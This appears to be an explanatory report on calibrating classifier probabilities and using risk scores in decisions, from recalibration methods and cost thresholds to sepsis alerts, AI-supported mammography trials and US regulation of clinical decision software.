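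Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression leave the model as it is and fit a correction to its output. They need cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on, since its performance on its training cases would look too good. The held-out cases should also resemble the ones the model will score in use, and treatment or loan refusals must not have altered their outcomes, which is hard to arrange in medicine and lending.

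**Platt scaling** adjusts the number z that many models compute and then turn into a probability with the formula σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A z of 0 means 50% and a z of 2.2 means 90%. The engineer collects z for the held-out cases, finds the two constants, a and b, for which σ(az + b) makes the observed outcomes most likely, and applies the same formula to new cases. For the 1,000 loans, a is about 0.6 and b about −0.4, which turns the stated 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% into 15%, 29%, 46% and 71%. Because there are only two constants to find, a few hundred cases may be enough if they include a fair number of positives. The method works badly if the error doesn't follow this smooth curve.

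**Temperature scaling** divides z by a single constant, T. If there are many classes, it divides the number for each class by the same T. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident but doesn't change which class is most likely. Guo and colleagues used the method to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. The method is less flexible with a yes-or-no outcome, because 50% remains 50% whatever T is, so no value of T could turn the lender's 60% into 45%.

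**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as a separate block. Whenever a block has a lower average than the one before it, the two are merged and take their joint average, and this repeats until the averages never fall. Six cases with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, end up with probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1. The example also shows the method's weakness, since the probability of 0 is based on one outcome and the probability of 1 on two. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 1,000 cases, but that is far too few for card fraud at a base rate of 0.1%, because 1,000 payments would contain about one fraud.

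The best method probably depends on the data available. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of Nizri and colleagues' rain forecasts from 8.9% to 0.8%, while Platt scaling cut it only to 3.8%. On Guo and colleagues' photographs, isotonic regression left an ECE of 5.0%, about four times that of temperature scaling. The rain data had about 14,500 days set aside for a yes-or-no question, whereas the photographs had 5,000 held-out images for 100 classes.

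### When to act

Let p be the probability that a case is positive. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, meaning how much worse it is to act on a negative case than to leave it alone. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, meaning how much worse it is to leave a positive case alone than to act on it. Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting risks p × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

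p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A doctor who uses this threshold will test many patients who probably don't have the disease. The threshold is 50% only if both errors are equally bad.

The costs can differ from case to case. Elkan (2001) gives an example for card payments in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $100 payment, C_FP is $22 and C_FN is $120, so the firm should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is 3.8%.

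Elkan warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A well-known German loan dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not that person would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost and lending to a good customer should count as a gain of 1. This correction matters for the bank's accounts but doesn't change whom the bank should refuse, because C_FP is still 1 and C_FN is still 5, which keeps the threshold at 1/6.

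Miscalibration changes the action only when the predicted and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the lender from the reliability table earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $7,000 on each default, so it should refuse anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. The model gives 500 borrowers a 10% risk, so the lender accepts them and expects a profit of $100,000. In fact 15% of them default, and the lender loses $100,000. If each default cost only $5,000, the threshold would be 16.7% and the lender would still be right to accept them, but it would earn $50,000 instead of the $200,000 it expected.

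A model can therefore look well calibrated overall and still be wrong near the threshold for action. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to data on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. They judged from its plot that the neural network was well calibrated. But at their 2% threshold, it missed 18% of the clots. Their counts imply that about 5% of the patients it gave a risk below 2% had a clot.

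If every case has the same costs, the lender can find the best cut-off by trying different ones on past cases, without converting the scores into probabilities. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes models, which tend to rank cases correctly even though their probabilities are too extreme. When costs vary, as in the card example, the firm needs accurate probabilities because each amount has its own threshold.

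As Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out, a threshold on a calibrated score is the best rule when the decision depends on the score alone. A doctor who has also examined the patient may know something that changes the probability, and should apply the threshold to the revised probability.

### When the base rate changes

A hospital builds a classifier in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have a disease. A general practice, where 2% have it, then starts using the classifier. The output for one patient there is a 50% probability of disease, but the patient's real risk is about 7.5%.

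The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A 20% base rate is odds of 0.25, and 50% is odds of 1. In the clinic, the patient's test results therefore multiplied the odds by 4. The general practice starts from odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.082, which is a probability of 7.5%. In general, if b is the old base rate and b′ the new one:

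new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 20%, they would treat this patient based on the uncorrected score but not the corrected one.

Elkan derives an equivalent formula, and so do Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Both derivations assume that only the mix of classes has changed. Patients with the disease must have the same range of symptoms and test results in both places, and so must patients without it.

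This assumption is safe when engineers changed the mix themselves. Because fraud is so rare, they may train a model on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, discarding most of the honest ones at random. If the true fraud rate is 0.1%, a payment the model scores at 90% has a corrected probability of only 0.9%. The assumption is riskier when a model moves to a new place. A general practitioner's patients, for example, are often at an earlier stage of a disease than a clinic's patients, so their results are less abnormal. The assumption can also fail when fraud doubles because of a new scam whose payments look nothing like the old frauds. The formula would then raise the scores of payments that resemble the old frauds and do little to catch the scam.

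The new base rate is often unknown too. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the new cases without waiting for their outcomes. Their procedure starts with the old base rate, corrects every case's probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal classes. When the true rate was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. The artificial data were built to satisfy the assumption, but a new hospital's patients may not satisfy it.

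Recalibrating on local cases is safer where outcomes are available, since it can also correct for other differences. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the models' training data.

### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 200 of them turn out to have it. The model is perfectly calibrated at that score. But if 800 of the patients are under 70 and 120 of those have the disease, the rate among younger patients is 15%, while the rate among the 200 older patients is 40%. If only patients with a predicted risk above 30% are treated, none of the older patients will be, even though the rate for their group is above the threshold.

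Engineers can check calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest grouping cases by how confident the human decision-maker was before seeing the score. A predicted risk of 20% might be right on average but too low for patients whose doctor was already worried, perhaps because the doctor had noticed something the model couldn't use.

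Calibration is hard to check in small groups. If 12 patients from a minority group each have a stated risk of 20%, anywhere from zero to five cases would be unsurprising, so their outcomes provide little evidence about whether the model is calibrated for that group.

### Two risks of 5%

A model may give two patients the same 5% risk, one on the evidence of 2,000 similar patients and the other on the evidence of 12. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 4.1% to 6.0% for the first patient and 0.4% to 41% for the second. (It is rough for so few cases, but the difference is real.)

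A large study can contain very little evidence about a particular patient. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose reporting each prediction with its effective sample size, the number of identical patients whose observed outcomes would give an equally certain estimate. In their example of 1,214 people with heart attacks, only 28 arrived in shock, and the effective sample size of a prediction for someone in shock was also about 28. The measure can be too reassuring, because it assumes that the model is correct and can become very large when the predicted risk is close to 0% or 100%.

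A developer's choices add a less visible kind of uncertainty. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients. When they kept the method fixed and only drew new training samples of 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average. When they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the training data, the span was 39 points. On average, 11% of the models placed a patient on the opposite side of the 10% risk threshold from the majority. With only 400 training patients, this share was 12%, so more data barely helped. The larger training sets were synthetic. Malignant tumours were also common, at 37%, which makes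 the span wider than it would be for a rare disease.

Models with the same AUC can give the same patient different risks. In Yusufujiang and colleagues' study, three models with an AUC of 0.84 gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, only the last of which is above the 2% threshold. Barreñada and colleagues don't dismiss such models, and a rule based on any of them can still improve results across all patients, even if nobody can say which estimate is right for a given patient.

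Uncertainty about a risk may not be a reason to change the decision. The threshold formula uses a single probability, and if that is the average over all the plausible values, the width of their range doesn't affect the expected loss from acting now. But the average may differ from the probability the model displays. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the plausible values is 4.7%, so he should decline.

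The range is more useful for deciding whether to find out more before acting. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. A range of 30% to 95% may not matter, because every value in it favours treatment. A range of 5% to 30% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so another test might settle the question. Riley and colleagues want models to report such ranges, especially since the ranges are wider for people with unusual characteristics or from groups with little data. They don't think doctors should show the ranges to every patient by default.

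### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a case without any training on that task. For example, a bank might ask it whether a customer's message describes fraud. There are two common ways to get a confidence score, the probability that the predicted class is right. One is to use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the word it chose as its answer. The other is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two scores are not interchangeable, since one can be well calibrated while the other isn't.

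*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested stated confidence and token probability on four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of questions. With Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, the average ECE was 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.283 for token probability. Random numbers did slightly better, at 0.223. Both measures were somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUC of 0.66 and 0.62), so they contained some information, but not enough to rely on.

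Stated confidence also took very few values, which left few thresholds to choose from. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values and wrote 95% more than half the time. A system that set aside the least confident 23.6% of the reviews would be 97.9% accurate on the rest, but to reach 98% it would have to set aside 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues produced more varied scores by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. With these scores, the system would reach 98% by setting aside 28.1%. The ECE hardly changed, though, and some commercial services don't supply token probabilities.

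Other results vary widely. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of Gemma, a Google model, without recalibration. Studies also disagree about which of the two numbers is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that this can depend on how researchers measure them, even for identical answers.

A language model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in the models' internal activity, while their stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale. Adjusting that activity brought the stated numbers closer to the internal estimate. Further training can also help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating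 Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it cut the ECE of a method based on agreement between repeated answers from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar kinds. The error on unfamiliar kinds after training was still higher than the error on familiar kinds before training.

None of these experiments used a bank's or hospital's own cases, so a firm would have to check and recalibrate the scores on its own data. Recalibration still can't separate cases that share a score. If a model writes 95% for half of customers' messages and is right on 80% of them, the bank can change the 95% to 80%, but it won't know which to check first.

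## What clinicians need from a score

Suppose a classifier estimates that a patient has a 12% risk of a serious infection. The doctor can treat now, order a test first or wait. The right choice depends on whether 12% is above the point at which testing or treating does more good than harm, and on whether 12% is a reasonable estimate for this patient at this moment.

### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out where that point lies in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first, from 1975, they put the threshold formula in medical terms. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the threshold is H / (B + H). If an antibiotic helps an infected patient nine times as much as it harms an uninfected one, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor should treat the patient with a 12%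 risk.

Their second paper, from 1980, adds the option of a test, which may do some harm of its own, R. If p is the probability of disease, testing is better than doing nothing when

p > [(1 − specificity) × H + R] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

and better than treating straight away when

p < [specificity × H − R] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Suppose B is 9, H is 1 and R is 0.05, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The two limits are then 1.8% and 47%. The doctor should neither test nor treat patients whose risk is below 1.8%, test those in between, and treat those above 47% without a test. Testing is pointless at high risk because a negative result wouldn't change the decision. A patient who starts at 50% still has a 10% risk after a negative result, which is the treatment threshold.

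The patient with a 12% risk should therefore have the test. A more precise score might put the risk at 8% or 30%, but the doctor would still order the test, whereas a change from 1% to 3% would alter the decision.

### Net benefit

A hospital that is thinking of buying a classifier has to consider all its patients at once. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

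net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the treatment threshold. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, this weight is 1/9, because a doctor who treats at that risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each ill patient treated.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 200 healthy patients. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9, or 0.058. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, as does treating everyone (0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9).

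A value of 0.058 means that using the classifier is worth as much as treating 58 ill patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones. Compared with treating everyone, it spares 700 healthy patients the treatment but misses 20 ill ones. Missing one ill patient counts as much as treating nine healthy ones, so the 20 missed patients offset 180 of the 700, and the gain is equivalent to 520 fewer unnecessary treatments.

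The same flags can be useless for a different treatment. If the treatment were so safe that the threshold was 2%, the classifier's net benefit would be 0.076, lower than the 0.082 from treating everyone. If the treatment were risky enough for a threshold of 30%, the classifier's net benefit would be −0.006, which is worse than treating nobody. A classifier that gives probabilities can flag different patients at each threshold, so researchers usually plot its net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers and Elkin called this plot a decision curve.

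The net benefit calculation assumes that doctors treat everyone the classifier flags and nobody else. It also leaves out the time they spend on alerts. A good net benefit on past records is a reason to try a classifier on a ward, but it doesn't show that patients there will do better.

### What a probability leaves out

A 12% risk is hard to act on without a time horizon. A 12% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years might lead to a conversation about statins, while the same risk in the next day would be an emergency.

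The doctor also needs to know which patients the developers tested the model on. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of prediction tools from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. The tools ranked patients less well than the company had reported, and their performance varied a lot between studies.

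A score can also repeat what the doctor already knows. If a doctor suspects an infection because of a fever and a high white cell count, a model that uses the same two facts adds little, and the doctor shouldn't treat its score as new evidence. The overlap is harder to spot when the model uses the doctor's own actions. Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect an infection, so patients in the records who had one ordered are more likely to be infected. A model that has learned this pattern will give a high score to a patient whose doctor already suspects an infection.

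Finally, there has to be time to act. An accurate warning that arrives after the doctor has started treatment is usually no help.

### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that continually recalculates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it gets too high.

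In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues ran the best-known test of such software, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They examined the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays, but only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients who developed it.

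Wong and colleagues also showed how much the time horizon matters. If staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to assess eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have to assess 109.

Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the warnings came in time, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model's predictions seem to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

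Other hospitals got better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in independent studies. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count successes. Many use one figure per patient, such as the highest score during the stay, so a high score can count as a success even if it came too late to be useful.

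Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a stricter definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own records, whereas the first version used one fixed formula everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement, but the model produced a great many alerts and most were still false.

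As with card fraud, a model can rank cases well and still send mostly false alerts, because most patients never develop sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends judging these models by their sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold the hospital will use. Local training is another reason for each hospital to do its own test, because it makes "version 2" a slightly different model in each place.

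These figures don't measure whether the alerts helped patients. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied this for TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

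The TREWS study was prospective but didn't randomise patients. Staff may confirm an alert faster on a well-run ward, or when the sepsis is a typical kind that responds well to treatment, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove such differences. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded the company that sells the system. The study is decent evidence that a prompt response to an alert is associated with better survival. Establishing whether switching the system on saves lives would take a randomised trial.

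Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) tested a much simpler alert in a randomized trial, switching it on in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alert used a rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. Among 60,055 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). A hospital that buys a machine learning model should probably compare it with a rule like this one, as well as with no alert.

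### The MASAI trial

Classifiers have a much better record in breast cancer screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need two radiologists.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

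*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next scheduled round or within two years of the last screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, and others grew later.

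| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
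| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a large randomised trial, radiologists at their normal work did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no change in false positives.

The score in the MASAI trial ranks mammograms by how suspicious they are and doesn't give a probability of cancer. Its makers intended about a tenth of mammograms to get each value, but only 7.2% got a 10, the highest score. The difference matters little for deciding which mammograms get a second reader, but a programme that hired radiologists on the assumption of 10% would have hired too many.

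Besides the score, the software also gave radiologists marks on suspicious areas of mammograms that scored 8 or more. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to show them, which the instructions said to do at the end of the reading. The score was visible from the start, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make readers more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones.

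Radiologists often disagreed with the software. It labelled 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled all of these women, about 400 more would have gone back for tests.

The AI group got the scores, the marks and the new reading rule together, so the trial doesn't show which of them accounts for the extra cancers detected. It also took place in one region, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

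### The reported 12% fall in interval cancers

Lund University's announcement of the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93). A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) considers this a clinically relevant improvement, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) called the decreases significant.

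The trial's 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

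The trial did establish non-inferiority. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. This is still valuable, because the programme needed far fewer readings and didn't miss many more cancers.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. There were 75 invasive ones compared with 89, and 38 larger than 2 cm compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

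The AI group's higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is not fully independent of the other results, because most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

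Finding these cancers did not necessarily help the women. The two kinds of cancer together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have made the true numbers similar, so most of the extra 65 are presumably cancers that would otherwise have come to light later, or never. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but finding one that would never have come to light is overdiagnosis, which exposes the woman to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

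The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

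### PRAIM, a larger study without randomisation

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with built-in AI.

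The viewer helped in two ways. It tagged the 57% of mammograms that the AI classified as clearly normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what the makers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks, and if they judged it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it.

This alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer, accounting for 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among those whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

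Overall, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

These figures are adjusted, which matters a great deal because the group without AI ended up with more than its share of suspicious mammograms. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that is useful for difficult cases.

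Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to cases that, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag, were about equally likely to have ended up in either group. Before this correction, detection per 1,000 was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. Their checks support the correction. In one, they compared groups that should not have differed and found almost no difference. Still, unlike in MASAI, the size of the benefit depends on a statistical model. Some of the team also work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

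The extra cancers in PRAIM also differed from those in MASAI. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger worry in PRAIM.

In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found it in 25 of 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Perhaps the tag made radiologists look less carefully, but this is only a hint because the cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomised.

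### AI as an independent reader

In MASAI the radiologist knew the AI's score while reading. The alternative is to let the AI and the radiologists read separately and then compare the results.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the screening of 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the result from Transpara, the AI software. If either radiologist found the mammogram suspicious, or if Transpara gave it a 10, the radiologists met to decide together whether to recall the woman.

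The two radiologists found 105 cancers between them, and the AI found 10 more, an increase of 9.5%. Adding the AI also raised the number of cases discussed at the meetings from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of women recalled for tests from 689 to 838, or about 15 more recalls for each extra cancer.

The AI and the radiologists tended to miss different cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Four cases are too few to show that the AI is worse at finding such cancers, but they are a reason not to judge it only by how many cancers it finds.

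Lehnen and colleagues also calculated the results for one radiologist working with the AI. The pair would have found an average of about 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, although the difference could be due to chance. Recalls would have been about the same, at 704 compared with 689. All these figures leave out cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed, because the study didn't wait to see who developed an interval cancer.

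ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women. The gain in detection was smaller than MASAI's, but the study assessed every woman both ways, so differences between groups of women can't explain the gain.

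*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI into its screening, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because other things may have changed over the same years.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found this problem across the literature. Five non-randomised studies together showed a 22% increase in detection, with a confidence interval of 8% to 37%. Three randomised or paired trials showed a 13% increase, with an interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Some of the gain in the non-randomised studies may have come from differences between the groups, which would explain why it was larger. The AUC of the AI alone averaged 0.89, but a new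 programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme should test a system on its own mammograms before using it.

### Should AI and radiologists divide the cases?

In most of these studies, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that this is often a mistake. Doctors who see an AI's answer tend to ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and checking it takes time. In one experiment, discussed later, radiologists made poor use of the probabilities they saw. Rajpurkar and Topol would rather give the AI and the doctor separate jobs. In one version, the AI reports the clearly normal scans by itself, and radiologists read the rest.

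PRAIM offers some support. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the AI group if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, close to the 17.6% increase when radiologists read everything. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among women whose mammograms were tagged as normal, about one for every 7,700 of these women.

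One reply is that 20 is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed. Eisemann and colleagues need two or three years of follow-up to count those. Another is that a programme that stopped reading the tagged mammograms would lose its simplest way of noticing that the AI had got worse, for example after a change of mammography machine.

In MASAI, radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks found more cancers without recalling many more healthy women, so the trial is also a counterexample to the claim that doctors and AI work badly together. But it is partly an example of dividing the work between them, because the score determined which mammograms got a second reader. No group in the trial had AI clear the low-scoring mammograms alone, so the trial doesn't show whether having one radiologist read them was worth the time.

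Some critics worry that radiologists who read only difficult mammograms might lose a sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees would have fewer routine cases to learn from. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the software missed a cancer in a mammogram that no doctor had seen.

Professional bodies have stayed cautious. In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) call AI an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule, though they also think it could replace one of the two readers. They wrote this before the final MASAI results. Ciurescu and colleagues also support AI as a second reader or for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

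The case for dividing the work is strongest for mammograms that the AI classifies as normal with high confidence, because they are numerous and few contain cancer. The obvious next step is to randomise low-scoring mammograms to one human reading or none and count interval cancers. The case is much weaker for tasks such as detecting sepsis, where no comparable evidence shows that software can safely clear patients by itself.

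### When decision support becomes a medical device

In the United States, some software of this kind needs the permission of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and some doesn't. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
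- It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is regulated as a device even if a radiologist makes every decision.

Risk scores are harder to classify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease went beyond a recommendation and was therefore a device. Developers complained that this covered simple calculators doctors had used for years. The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026. For example, it said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool that estimates long-term risk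 from a few familiar measurements, and shows the doctor how, probably now has a better chance of staying outside the rules.

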